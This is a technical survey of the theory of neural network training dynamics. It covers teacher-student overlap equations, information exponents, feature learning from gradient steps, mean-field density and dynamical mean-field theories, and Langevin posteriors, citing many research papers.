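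Both outputs depend on x only through K + M numbers, the local fields zᵢ = wᵢ·x and uₙ = βₙ·x. For random x these are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the overlaps

Rᵢₙ = wᵢ·βₙ,  Qᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ,  Tₙₘ = βₙ·βₘ.

So the student's expected error on new inputs depends on its weights only through R and Q, since T is constant.

The same overlaps also determine how training proceeds if every example is new, as Saad and Solla showed in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* in 1995. In this online setting, one step of gradient descent is

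wᵢ → wᵢ + (η/d) e σ′(zᵢ) x,

where e is the teacher's output minus the student's. The inner product of this step with βₙ contains x only through the local fields, so Rᵢₙ changes by (η/d) e σ′(zᵢ)uₙ. If t is the number of examples divided by d, averaging over x gives

dRᵢₙ/dt = η⟨e σ′(zᵢ)uₙ⟩,
dQᵢⱼ/dt = η⟨e σ′(zᵢ)zⱼ + e σ′(zⱼ)zᵢ⟩ + η²⟨e² σ′(zᵢ)σ′(zⱼ)⟩.

The last term comes from the squared length of x, which is close to d. The averages are over Gaussian variables whose covariances are R, Q and T, so the equations are closed. They are also nearly deterministic, because over d steps the systematic changes of size 1/d add up to order 1, while the random ones mostly cancel and add up to about 1/√d. According to Saad and Solla's *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, the equations become exact as the input dimension grows, for any number of hidden neurons in either network.

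When each network has two neurons and 10,000 inputs, seven overlaps replace the student's 20,000 weights. If the second layer also trains, the closed set of variables includes its weights too, as in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks* (2019). The reduction relies on random inputs that are new at each step, which make the joint distribution of the local fields a sufficient description, as *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (2022) points out. It needs no assumption about the form of the weights.

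### The symmetric plateau

Swapping two hidden neurons doesn't change a network's output, and this symmetry causes a plateau in learning. Saad and Solla traced the plateau to an unstable fixed point of their equations at which every student neuron has the same overlap with every teacher neuron, as Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) recount in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*.

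The case of two neurons in each network can be worked out by hand. Let σ(z) = erf(z/√2), an S-shaped function for which the Gaussian averages have simple formulas, and let β₁ and β₂ be perpendicular unit vectors. If the student's weights start near zero, its error, measured as half the mean squared error, starts at about 1/3. At a small learning rate, both student neurons first move close to (β₁ + β₂)/√6, where the error is 0.0116 and the gradient vanishes. The error has then fallen by more than 96 per cent, although neither neuron has aligned with a single teacher direction.

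Exactly identical neurons would stay there forever. But if one neuron is slightly closer to β₁ and the other to β₂, the difference grows as e^(0.066ηt) in the linearised equations, or tenfold every 35 units of ηt. An initial difference of 0.01 therefore takes about 70 units to reach order 1. Each neuron then turns towards its own teacher direction, a change known as specialisation, and the error falls to zero.

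Extra student neurons don't remove the plateau. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) analyses students with more neurons than their teacher, and finds that the height of the plateau doesn't depend on the student's width, but its length is proportional to it. The plateau also occurs when networks train on a fixed dataset instead of fresh data. *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines* applies an equilibrium theory to this case, and finds a sudden transition from unspecialised to specialised neurons at a critical number of examples. The theory also matched the plateaus in simulations of stochastic gradient descent at small learning rates.

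### One direction and the information exponent

When there is one teacher neuron and one student neuron, and both weight vectors have length 1, the reduced model has a single variable, the overlap m = w·β between the student's weights w and the teacher's weights β. A random start in d dimensions gives an overlap of about 1/√d, so almost all the difficulty may be in moving m away from zero. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) worked out how long this takes in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*.

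The expected loss L depends only on m. Gradient flow that keeps w at length 1 moves it along the part of β perpendicular to w, which has squared length 1 − m², so

dm/dt = −L′(m)(1 − m²).

To find L, expand the output function in Hermite polynomials hⱼ, which are proportional to z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. For two Gaussian variables z and u of variance 1 and correlation m, the average of hⱼ(z)hₗ(u) is mʲ if j = l and zero otherwise. If the output function is Σcⱼhⱼ, half the expected squared error is therefore

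L(m) = Σⱼ cⱼ²(1 − mʲ).

When m is small, the lowest power dominates. The information exponent k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which cⱼ is not zero, and the leading equation is

dm/dt = k cₖ² m^(k−1).

For k = 1, the push towards β is constant. For k = 2, it is proportional to the current overlap m, as for a mode in a two-layer linear network. For larger k, it is even weaker when m is small.

With 10,000 inputs, m starts at about 0.01. The times in the table assume cₖ = 1. The time for m to reach 0.5 omits the factor 1 − m², and including it would change the results for k ≥ 2 by less than 4 per cent. The time from 0.5 to 0.9 includes the factor. The last column shows how the number of examples needed in online learning grows with d, ignoring constants and, for k ≥ 2, further logarithmic factors.

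| k | Output function | Time from 0.01 to 0.5 | Time from 0.5 to 0.9 | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | 0.5 | 0.9 | d |
| 2 | z² − 1 | 2 | 0.6 | d log d |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | 33 | 0.6 | d² |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 1,250 | 0.7 | d³ |

The exponent k has a very large effect while the overlap m is small, but hardly matters once m is substantial. For k = 3 the solution is m(t) = 1/(1/m₀ − 3t), so if m starts at 0.01, half the time is spent reaching about 0.02. ReLU and sigmoid functions have k = 1, while z² and |z| have k = 2. Combining functions can change the exponent abruptly. Both z and z³ have k = 1, but z³ − 3z has k = 3 because the linear parts cancel.

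For k ≥ 3, noise makes the number of examples in the last column much larger than the equation for m alone implies. The equation gives a time of order d^((k−2)/2). With a step size of η/d, M examples amount to a time of ηM/d, so at η = 1 and d = 10,000 the case k = 3 would take only 330,000 examples without noise. But each example also changes m by a random amount of about η/d, and over M examples these changes add up to about η√M/d. To keep this below the initial overlap of 1/√d, η can be at most about √(d/M), which limits the time to about √(M/d). Setting √(M/d) equal to d^((k−2)/2) gives M = d^(k−1), or about 10⁸ examples for k = 3. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that this scaling is correct up to logarithmic factors.

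In their simulations with 3,000 inputs, runs from random starts did not follow a common curve while they searched for β. Runs that started at m = 0.5 stayed close to the deterministic solution for both z² and z³ − 3z. The reduced equation therefore describes individual runs well only after they have found the direction. Before that, it explains how the difficulty scales, but noise determines when a particular run escapes. The order of limits also matters. If d goes to infinity at fixed t, m starts at exactly zero and, for k ≥ 2, stays there.

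The sign of the initial overlap can also matter. For even k, a network that starts with m < 0 learns −β, which is just as good as β when the output function is even. For odd k, such a network drifts back towards m = 0.

These results assume that the student uses the correct output function. If it uses Σbⱼhⱼ instead, each cⱼ² in the equation for m becomes bⱼcⱼ. Ben Arous and colleagues give an example in which the loss is −m² + m⁴ plus a constant. Training then aligns w only partly with the target direction, and m stays near 0.71. If a linear student is trained to fit z² − 1, the expected loss doesn't depend on m, and w moves at random.

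### What the first gradient step finds

The case k = 1 differs from the rest because a single large-batch step can find the direction. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, study the first step of a network with N hidden neurons on n examples, where N, n and the input dimension d grow in proportion. The output is (1/√N)Σaᵢσ(wᵢ·x) with small random aᵢ, so it starts near zero and the error on each example is nearly the label itself. Gradient descent then moves wᵢ in proportion to

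aᵢ(1/n)Σⱼ yⱼσ′(wᵢ·xⱼ)xⱼ.

The derivative σ′ is the sum of its average μ and a remainder that averages to zero. The average contributes μaᵢg, where g = (1/n)Σⱼyⱼxⱼ is the same vector for every neuron. Only the coefficient aᵢ differs, so this part of the change is a rank-one matrix. The remainder's contribution differs between neurons and largely averages out. Ba and colleagues prove that, measured by the largest effect on any one direction, this contribution is smaller than the whole gradient by a factor of about √n, up to logarithmic factors.

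The vector g estimates the correlation between the output and each input. If the output is a function of β·x, then g is c₁β plus sampling noise, so g contains only noise when c₁ = 0. For a noiseless ReLU target and four examples per input dimension, the squared cosine between g and β is 2/3.

Alignment in g doesn't guarantee visible alignment in the weights, because the step adds g to a large random matrix. Ba and colleagues find that the leading singular vector of the new weight matrix overlaps with β when the rank-one change is larger than (N/d)^(1/4). Below this threshold, the overlap vanishes in the limit.

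The output weights are refit on fresh data to measure whether the new representation is useful. With a learning rate of order 1, the step always improves on random features if μ and c₁ are non-zero. But the network can't do better than the best linear function of the inputs, which for a ReLU target leaves about 27 per cent of the variance unexplained. With a learning rate of order √N, a single step in the same direction can go beyond this limit for some targets.

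Taking more small steps doesn't necessarily help. For activation functions with σ(−z) = −σ(z), Ba and colleagues prove that the linear limit also holds after any fixed number of steps at the small learning rate. Their theorem doesn't cover cases where the number of steps grows with the dataset, and in simulations the linear description could fail after longer training.

Later steps can find new directions by building on earlier ones. If the target is u₁ + u₁u₂, where u₁ = β₁·x and u₂ = β₂·x, the first step finds β₁ because of the linear term. Once the neurons respond to u₁, the product u₁u₂ is effectively a linear signal in u₂ whose sign the network can account for, so β₂ becomes easy to find. Zhou and colleagues describe earlier work on such "staircases", in which the largest jump in degree between one direction and the next determines how long training takes.

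A second pass over the same examples also adds correlations between the inputs and nonlinear functions of the output to the gradient. Since xⱼ·xⱼ is large, the first step shifts wᵢ·xⱼ by an amount that depends on yⱼ, so σ′(wᵢ·xⱼ) depends on yⱼ too on the next pass. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of yz is zero, but the average of y³z is 324. A direction that takes about d² examples to find in online learning can therefore show up after two passes over far fewer. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) cites proofs that networks can learn polynomial targets of one direction from about d examples, up to logarithms, by reusing data. The information exponent therefore measures how hard a target is to learn when each example appears only once.

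### A threshold in the amount of data

Some directions remain hidden even then. If y = z², z and −z are equally likely for any given y, so z is uncorrelated with every function of y. Montanari and Wang call such directions hard, and they allow both hard and easy directions in the same task. For a generic function of u₁ and u₂ that stays the same when the two are swapped, β₁ + β₂ is easy and β₁ − β₂ is hard.

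In one model, gradient descent trains the first layer of a two-layer network on the same n examples at every step. The inputs are Gaussian vectors of dimension d, and n and d grow at a fixed ratio. The first layer can gain overlap with easy directions in a number of steps that doesn't grow with d, but it can't do this for hard directions. While it has no overlap with the hard directions, the systematic part of the gradient doesn't point towards them, so further progress depends on the curvature of the loss.

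For a single neuron, the curvature is given by the matrix

H = (1/n)Σᵢ gᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ,

where gᵢ depends on the label and the neuron's current response to example i. Most eigenvalues of H form a continuous band that reflects the randomness of the inputs. With enough examples per dimension, one negative eigenvalue separates from the band, and its eigenvector overlaps with the hard direction. The loss then curves downward towards the missing feature. With too few examples, sampling noise hides this direction among all the others.

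Montanari and Wang computed the critical ratio of examples to input dimensions for phase retrieval, the task y = (β·x)². For one neuron with the GeLU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU, the predicted ratio is about 6.0. They ran 60 trials at each setting with 1,000 to 4,000 inputs, and counted a run as successful if the final cosine between w and β was at least 0.5. The success rate rose sharply from near zero to near one around the predicted ratio. For another activation, which is quadratic near zero, theory and simulations both gave about 3.6.

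The best algorithms for this task need only 0.5 examples per dimension, so gradient descent with the GeLU neuron needs twelve times as much data as necessary. In effect, it searches for β with a matrix H whose weights gᵢ come from the activation and the loss, and these weights are not the best ones for finding β. In this example, early training raises the threshold computed from the curvature from about 4.35 at the start to 5.85 after ten steps, during which the neuron only overfits. Starting from a good spectral estimate of β instead of random weights reduced the data requirement about fivefold.

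Above the threshold, learning can resemble grokking. With 5,000 inputs, the training loss fell first while the test loss stayed high, and the test loss dropped only later, when the neuron aligned with β. The neuron aligned after about 300 steps at 10 examples per dimension and about 100 steps at 15. At 5 it never aligned, and at 50 it learned quickly with almost no gap between training and test loss. The delay grows near the threshold because the negative eigenvalue has barely separated from the band. Unlike networks in the usual examples of grokking, the neuron never fitted its training data completely. One GeLU neuron can't represent z², and in a run at 17.5 examples per dimension both losses levelled off at about 0.6.

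Montanari and Wang prove where the eigenvalue separates after a fixed number of steps, and in the limit of many steps if the early dynamics settle down. The simulations support the hypothesis that gradient descent then follows this eigenvector. The theory covers one neuron or very many neurons, but not a small number.

### Where the overlaps multiply or stop closing

The overlap equations no longer close when the inputs have unequal variances. If the inputs have covariance Σ, the local fields have covariances such as wᵀΣβ instead of w·β. Gradient descent multiplies the error signal by x, which brings in another factor of Σ, so the equation for wᵀΣβ contains wᵀΣ²β, the equation for that contains wᵀΣ³β, and so on. If Σ has only two distinct variances, the theory can track the overlaps separately in the two corresponding subspaces. With a broad spectrum of variances, it needs many more variables.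 But input structure can also make learning easier. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which correlations between hidden variables lower the effective information exponent, and work in which a few high-variance input directions have a similar effect.

Reusing data causes a different failure, in which the current overlaps alone no longer determine what happens next. After a network has trained on x, its weights depend on x, so the local field w·x is no longer a sum of independent terms. In *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets*, Coolen and Saad (2000) find that the local fields are no longer Gaussian when the size of the training set is proportional to the number of inputs. Montanari and Wang handle the first steps with dynamical mean-field theory, which tracks correlations between the weights at every pair of times and the response of later weights to earlier disturbances. The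 number of variables doesn't depend on d, but it grows with the number of steps.

With many target directions, the overlap matrices may no longer simplify the problem. If a student and a teacher each have 1,000 hidden neurons and 1,000 inputs, the student has a million weights, but R and Q together contain about 1.5 million distinct entries. Zhou and colleagues analyse this regime, in which width and input dimension grow in proportion, by following the distribution of overlaps instead of each overlap. Before specialisation, they treat the overlaps as Gaussian, which reduces the online dynamics to a few collective variables that describe how the student learns the linear and quadratic parts of the target. Individual overlaps stay as small as 1/√d during this phase, so the student improves without any neuron matching a teacher neuron.

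This Gaussian closure fails when the neurons specialise, and Zhou and colleagues found no small closed system to replace it. They estimate that specialisation takes on the order of H^r/(log H)^(r−2) steps, where H is the number of hidden neurons and r is the lowest degree above two in the Hermite expansion of the activation function. For erf, r is 3, and for ReLU it is 4.

If the output function is unknown, the reduced model must track more variables, even when there is only one target direction. In *Singular perturbations and hierarchical learning in two-layer neural networks*, Gerbelot and Mourrat study a wide student network that must learn both β and the function applied to β·x. Each neuron has its own overlap sᵢ and output weight aᵢ, and the neurons influence one another through the averages of aᵢsᵢʲ. With infinitely many neurons, the state is a distribution over pairs (a, s) instead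 of a single value of m.

Gerbelot and Mourrat analyse the case where the output weights learn faster than the first layer by a factor 1/ε. The network learns the constant part of the function on a timescale of about ε and the linear part on a timescale of about √ε, both up to logarithms, while the quadratic part takes at least about ε^(1/4). Berthier, Montanari and Zhou had earlier predicted the timescales of the higher-degree parts by leaving out the terms for the parts already learned. Gerbelot and Mourrat prove that this simplification is wrong from the quadratic part onward, because the network has to keep the constant and linear parts correct while it learns the next one. In their simulations, a small fraction of neurons grew a great deal during the quadratic stage, and the others rearranged to compensate.

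## Infinitely wide networks as a distribution of neurons

Overlap equations follow each hidden neuron separately, so their number grows with the network's width. A very wide network can instead be described by the fraction of its neurons that have each setting of the weights. Four groups derived an equation for this distribution in 2018. The equation doesn't require Gaussian inputs or a known target direction, but solving it means finding a whole function instead of a few numbers.

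### Why the factor 1/N matters

Consider a two-layer network whose output is an average over N neurons,

f(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x).

Suppose training has to change the output by about 1, and each of the N neurons changes its term aᵢσ(wᵢ·x) by δ. If the sum of the terms is divided by N, the output changes by N·δ/N = δ, so δ must be about 1 at any width. If the sum is divided by √N instead, the output changes by √N·δ, so δ only has to be about 1/√N. With 10,000 neurons, each term has to change by about 1 in the first case but only by about 0.01 in the second.

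The neural tangent kernel is an average over neurons under both 1/√N and 1/N scaling, once the learning rate under 1/N scaling is multiplied by N to make up for the smaller gradients. When each neuron changes by δ, this average also changes by about δ. As N grows, the kernel therefore stops changing during training under 1/√N scaling but keeps changing under 1/N scaling.

### The equation for the density

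Let θ = (a, w) stand for one neuron's weights. Half the expected squared error is

L = C − (1/N) Σᵢ F(θᵢ) + (1/2N²) Σᵢⱼ K(θᵢ, θⱼ),

where C is a constant, F(θ) is the average of y·aσ(w·x), and K(θ, θ′) is the average product of two neurons' terms. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, treat the neurons as particles with these interactions. F pulls neurons towards weights that correlate with the target, and K pushes them away from weights whose contribution other neurons already make. With the rescaled learning rate, gradient flow is

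dθᵢ/dt = −∇V(θᵢ),  V(θ) = −F(θ) + (1/N) Σⱼ K(θ, θⱼ).

V(θ) is the average of (f(x) − y)aσ(w·x), the correlation between a neuron's term and the network's current error. All neurons move downhill on the same surface V, and together they determine its shape. Relabeling the neurons doesn't change the network, so its state is the density ρ(θ, t), the fraction of neurons with weights near θ.

To see how ρ changes, take any smooth function χ(θ) and average it over the neurons. By the chain rule, the average changes at the rate −∫∇χ·∇V ρ dθ. Integrating by parts, and using the fact that this holds for every χ, gives

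∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇V),  V(θ) = −F(θ) + ∫K(θ, θ′)ρ(θ′)dθ′.

The same kind of equation describes a fluid that flows without gaining or losing mass. The equation holds exactly for a finite network, whose density consists of N spikes. In the infinite-width limit, the starting density is smooth instead.

*A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) derives the equation from stochastic gradient descent that uses each example only once. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos obtain similar results, as do Chizat and Bach in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (2018).

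The network's output follows the same neural tangent kernel equation as in lazy training, except that the kernel is now an average over ρ and changes as the neurons move. The loss is also a convex function of ρ, but this doesn't guarantee that training reaches the global minimum because, as Mei and colleagues point out, neurons move continuously and can't jump. If the density consists of two separate clumps, for example, the fraction of neurons in each stays fixed while the clumps remain apart.

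Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden argue that training still reaches zero error if the output weights are also trained, the initial density covers every possible w, the network can represent the target, and the density converges. Mei and colleagues give an example without output weights where training can fail. Their activation function dips before it rises, and two runs that differed only in the size of the initial weights ended with very different errors. The density equation predicted both outcomes.

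### From a function to a few numbers

The density is the same for every ordering of the neurons, but it is still a function of d + 1 variables for a network with d inputs. With 40 inputs, a grid with ten points per axis would need 10⁴¹ points. Training an ordinary network with a few hundred neurons approximates the solution with far less computation. A theorist needs a symmetry, or a target that depends on few input directions, to reduce the density to a function of a few variables.

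Mei and colleagues study two classes of Gaussian inputs with the same mean, where the standard deviation in every direction is 1 + Δ in one class and 1 − Δ in the other. Only the length of an input helps to classify it, so if the density of weight vectors starts out rotationally symmetric, it stays that way. The only unknown is then the distribution of r, the length of a neuron's weight vector. Simulations with 40-dimensional inputs and 800 neurons closely matched the solution of the one-variable equation for this distribution. A finite network has the symmetry only approximately, because no finite set of weight vectors looks the same after every rotation.

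If all neurons are also assumed to end with the same length r*, the distribution is described by that one number. To test this assumption, Mei and colleagues place all the neurons at r* and check whether a single neuron could reduce V by moving to another length. In high dimensions, none can as long as Δ is below about 0.47. Above that value, the assumption is wrong because the best distribution contains different lengths.

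In another task, the two classes differ only within 60 of the 320 input dimensions, which the network has to find. For a ReLU network, the density then depends on four numbers per neuron: its output weight, its bias, and the lengths of its weight vector inside and outside the relevant subspace. This reduced equation reproduced the loss of an 800-neuron network, including its long plateaus.

If the target depends on one direction β, two variables can be enough. Suppose all weight vectors have length 1 and random directions, all output weights start at the same value a, and d is large. Every neuron then has nearly the same overlap m = w·β, which starts close to zero. The weight vectors still differ, but only in directions perpendicular to β, where they are also nearly perpendicular to one another. Two different neurons therefore have overlap m². If the activation function is Σcⱼhⱼ and the target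 applies the same function to β·x, the equations that Montanari (2025), in *Dynamical phenomena in nonlinear learning*, gives for this setting become

da/dt = g(m) − a g(m²),
dm/dt = a(1 − m²)(g′(m) − a m g′(m²)),  with g(q) = Σⱼ cⱼ²qʲ.

For the function (h₁ + h₂)/√2, g(q) = (q + q²)/2, and the loss is 0.5 at the starting point a = 1, m = 0. By t = 2, a has grown to 1.27 and m to 0.78, and the loss has fallen by 97 per cent to 0.014. Each neuron still points about 39 degrees away from β, but the network computes nearly the right function because the neurons' errors in other directions average out. The neurons turn the rest of the way slowly, with 1 − m shrinking roughly as 2/t, because the loss now hardly depends on m. The neurons in a wide network can therefore represent a feature accurately together even when none of them is well aligned with it.

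Adding random noise and weight decay at every step also simplifies the description, because the density then approaches a unique stationary state. *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Shang, Wakayama and colleagues, 2026) studies such states for weight vectors of fixed length and Gaussian inputs. When the noise is weak, the neurons concentrate near the target directions, even though noise spreads them out. Posterior mean-field theories start from such stationary states.

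### Learning first, overfitting much later

The two-variable equations use the expected error, so they can't describe overfitting. Montanari presents joint work with Pierfrancesco Urbani on training the network repeatedly on the same n noisy examples, with n proportional to N·d.

If the output weights start at order 1, training has two widely separated stages. Over times of order 1, the neurons align with β, and training and test error fall together. The density equation is correct at this stage. Over times of order N, the output weights grow to order √N and the training error approaches zero, while the test error ends up far above the training error. The overlap with β vanishes, so the network loses the feature it had learned and ends up behaving like a lazy network.

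The long delay follows from a bound on the gap between test and training error. The bound is proportional to the average size of the output weights divided by √N, so while the output weights are of order 1, the gap is at most of order 1/√N. The weights have to grow to order √N before the network can fit the noise. If they start at that size, training is lazy from the beginning. Montanari therefore recommends small output weights and stopping early.

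The slow stage has its own reduced description, which is clearest when the labels are pure noise. In that case, one number, γ = a/√N, is enough to track the training error. If γ is fixed, the training error can reach zero only when γ exceeds a threshold that depends on the amount of data. If γ can change, it rises slowly towards that threshold, and the training error stays close to the lowest value gradient flow can reach at the current γ.

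These results combine theorems with an approximation that replaces the errors on the training examples with a Gaussian process of the same mean and covariance. The theorem on overfitting bounds the gap by a constant times (a₀ + a₁t)²√(d/n), where a₀ and a₁ are constants. Since n is proportional to N·d, the bound guarantees a small gap only for times well below N^(1/4). The longer delay, of order N, comes from the approximate equations.

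### How wide is wide enough

Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden calculate that the output of a network with N neurons differs from the infinite-width prediction by about 1/√N at any fixed time. Late in training, the difference can shrink to about 1/N, because gradient descent corrects errors from the random starting weights as it does any other error. For 800 neurons, these differences are about 0.035 and 0.001, ignoring constants. With fresh random batches, the late difference falls to about 1/N only if the batch size grows at least as fast as N². When they trained networks to reproduce a physical energy function of up to 25 variables, the errors followed the predicted scaling.

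Proven guarantees are weaker for long runs. The bound of Mei and colleagues also falls roughly as 1/√N if the learning rate is small enough, but it contains a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run, T. They don't expect to remove this factor in general, because training may be unstable. Near a saddle, for instance, a finite network can leave the plateau earlier or later than the density equation predicts.

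### Dynamical mean-field theory for deeper networks

In a two-layer network, each neuron has d + 1 weights, however wide the network is. In a deeper network, a neuron in the second hidden layer has a weight for every neuron in the first, so a density over its weights would need to be defined on a space whose dimension grows with the width N. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden avoid this problem by letting only the last hidden layer become wide. Bordelon and Pehlevan, in *Self-consistent dynamical field theory of kernel evolution in wide neural networks* (2023), instead use a dynamical mean-field theory to follow how each neuron's activation changes over time.

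Let h(t) be the activations of one layer on a given input after t steps, and let W(t) be the weights to the next layer, which has the same width. Each step adds an outer product to the weights,

W(t) = W(0) + (1/√N) Σₛ g(s)h(s)ᵀ,

where g(s) is the backward signal at step s, including the error and the learning rate. The summed inputs to the next layer are then

z(t) = W(t)h(t)/√N = W(0)h(t)/√N + Σₛ C(t, s)g(s),  C(t, s) = h(t)·h(s)/N.

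C is the correlation function, which extends the layer's kernel to pairs of times. With several training inputs, it also compares different inputs.

The term with W(0) would be simple random noise if h(t) were independent of W(0). But backpropagation multiplies the backward signal by W(0)ᵀ, so earlier updates have made h(t) depend on W(0)ᵀg(s). Multiplying by W(0) again gives W(0)W(0)ᵀg(s)/N, which for initial weights of variance 1 is g(s) plus noise. The calculation therefore also needs a response function R(t, s), which measures how much a small disturbance at step s changes a neuron's average activation at step t. Each neuron then obeys

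zᵢ(t) = uᵢ(t) + Σₛ (R(t, s) + C(t, s))gᵢ(s),

where uᵢ is Gaussian noise whose covariance between two times is C(t, s). A similar equation describes the backward signals. As Bordelon, in *Mean Field Approaches to Learning Dynamics in Deep Networks*, puts it, all neurons obey independent random dynamics, while averages over those dynamics determine the correlation and response functions. A theorist can find these functions by iteration:

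1. Guess C and R for every layer.
2. Draw many random histories u with covariance C, and follow one neuron for each.
3. Average over these neurons to calculate new values of C and R.
4. Repeat until the values stop changing.

The amount of computation doesn't depend on the width, but it rises steeply with the amount of data and the length of training. With 100 inputs and 1,000 steps, C has 10⁵ rows and 10⁵ columns in each layer, or 10¹⁰ entries. The standard way of drawing random histories with this covariance takes about 10¹⁵ operations. The method is therefore practical only for small datasets and short runs, where training the network itself would usually take less computation. It is mainly useful for explaining the effects of the width, the learning rate and the output scale.

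A single number multiplies the learned terms and sets how lazy or rich training is. When it is positive, the kernels change during training even at infinite width. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that their solutions predicted the training of networks with various widths, depths and strengths of feature learning.

### When learned directions appear in the weights

The correlation and response functions also predict how the weight matrices change. Once a direction that training adds to a random weight matrix is strong enough, it produces a singular value outside the band of the others, much like the separated eigenvalue in phase retrieval. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) calculates when this happens. The added directions depend on the random matrix because training starts from it, whereas standard formulas assume they are independent. The paper uses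 C and R to account for this dependence.

They first tested the theory on a tanh network with three hidden layers, ten inputs and a target that depends on one direction. The theory accurately predicted both the changing kernels and the outliers. Solving the equations for image classifiers took too much computation, so they checked only the general pattern there. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a few outliers left the band while the rest of the band stayed in place. The outliers moved in similar ways in networks of width 256 and 2,048.

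This helps in choosing learning rates. In linear networks, the largest stable learning rate depends on the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, which depends on the outliers. This eigenvalue was nearly the same at all widths under μP, a set of scaling rules that extends the 1/N idea to deep networks, but varied strongly with width under the scaling that leads to lazy training. A learning rate tuned on a narrow network should therefore also suit a wider one under μP.

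Training changed the shape of the whole band, rather than producing a few outliers, in a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, and in GPT-style language models trained on 4 billion tokens. Lauditi and colleagues suspect that the number of outputs explains the difference. One step of gradient descent can add about as many directions as there are outputs, which is ten for CIFAR-10. The language models have about 50,000 outputs, one for each token, and one of these models has a width of only 768, so a single step could change every direction. In a linear model with as many outputs as neurons, one step did change the whole band, but the theory doesn't yet cover later steps. The evidence for reducing learning to a few directions is therefore stronger for tasks with few outputs than for language modelling.

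### Neurons trained one at a time

If neurons interact only through the network's average output, a new neuron trained against a fixed average should end up like the others. Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan (2026) tested this in *Mean field sequence*. They trained a wide two-layer network on a task with two inputs, using unlimited data and a bounded activation function. Because there are two inputs, each neuron's input weights are a point in the plane, and after training the points formed a cloverleaf.

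Vaintrob and Greenspan then fixed this network as a background and trained 2,048 single neurons separately, each from its own random start. Each neuron learned to predict the difference between the target and the background's output. Although these neurons never interacted, together they formed the same cloverleaf, and a network built from them had a very similar loss. When the background was closer to the lazy regime, the new neurons did not reproduce its distribution. This control shows that the agreement depends on having the right background and isn't guaranteed by the task or the training method.

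A reader of *Mean field sequence* asked in a comment why the neurons' combined output resembles the background, instead of the remainder, if they train on what is left after subtracting the background's output. In mean-field theory, a single neuron is too small to remove the remaining error, so every new neuron responds to the same error in full. Self-consistency requires the average of these responses to equal the background's output. The background must leave some error, as it would with weight decay or noise, or the new neurons would have nothing to learn.

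In the same discussion, Vaintrob estimates that N independently drawn neurons reproduce the ideal output to within about log(N)/√N on almost all inputs, which is about 0.17 for 2,048 neurons, ignoring constants. The experiment supports the mean-field description of the trained state, but it doesn't test the predicted path of training. It also has only two inputs, which is a favourable case because 2,048 points can cover a plane densely but not a space with hundreds of dimensions.

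### Limits with depth

Vaintrob and Greenspan expect mean-field theory to work best for shallow networks, or for shallow mechanisms within deep ones. In a two-layer network, each neuron responds directly to the input, but neurons in deeper networks respond to a representation that other neurons are still changing.

Infinite width doesn't in itself prevent a network from learning complex, layered computations. In *Generalization and infinite width*, Vaintrob describes a joint proof with Kaarel Hänni for networks with bounded activation functions and binary inputs. It shows that if a network can learn a function with a width and number of examples polynomial in the number of inputs, an infinitely wide network under mean-field scaling can also learn it from polynomially many examples. Neurons in the wide network can perform different functions, such as the gates of a logic circuit, with many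 neurons performing each one. The proof applies to the posterior, not to gradient descent, and its bounds get much worse with depth.

The theory also depends on many neurons sharing each job. If a mechanism relies on one neuron or a small group, removing one of those neurons changes the background for all the others, so neurons can no longer be treated as independent draws from a distribution. Vaintrob notes that researchers have found such specialised neurons in vision models, and expects these cases to need a separate theory.

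## Amplification along one feature direction in mean-field theories

The density equation and dynamical mean-field theory follow a network through training. Other mean-field theories calculate only the state that a network reaches after very long training with added noise, but they can show how the learned features depend on the amount of data, the noise and the width. They also cover both feature learning in which every neuron shifts slightly towards a feature and feature learning in which a few neurons change completely while the rest stay as they were.

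### From noisy training to the posterior

Langevin training adds random noise to every step of gradient descent:

θ → θ − η∇U + √(2ηT) ξ,  U = L + ½γ|θ|².

Here γ is the strength of weight decay, ξ is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and the temperature T sets the strength of the noise. Let p(θ) be the probability density of the weights over many runs. For small steps, the gradient produces a flow of probability −p∇U, and the noise produces a flow −T∇p. The distribution stops changing when these flows cancel, which gives

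p(θ) ∝ exp(−U/T) = exp(−γ|θ|²/2T) exp(−L/T).

In Bayesian terms, the first factor is the prior, the distribution that the weights would have without data, in which each weight is Gaussian with variance T/γ. The second factor is larger for weights that fit the data better. If L is half the sum of squared errors, this factor has the form of the likelihood for labels with Gaussian noise of variance κ = T. The product of the two factors is the posterior.

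The posterior does not depend on the initial weights or the learning rate, so it does not describe the path of a training run. But the end state can change abruptly as the data, the noise or the width varies. For example, Shang and colleagues prove that the concentration of neurons near the target directions changes sharply at a noise level of about 1 in their units.

Langevin noise is equally strong in every direction, unlike the small-batch noise that makes neurons collapse onto one another in the work of Chen and colleagues. The posterior is therefore only a proxy for the end state of ordinary training.

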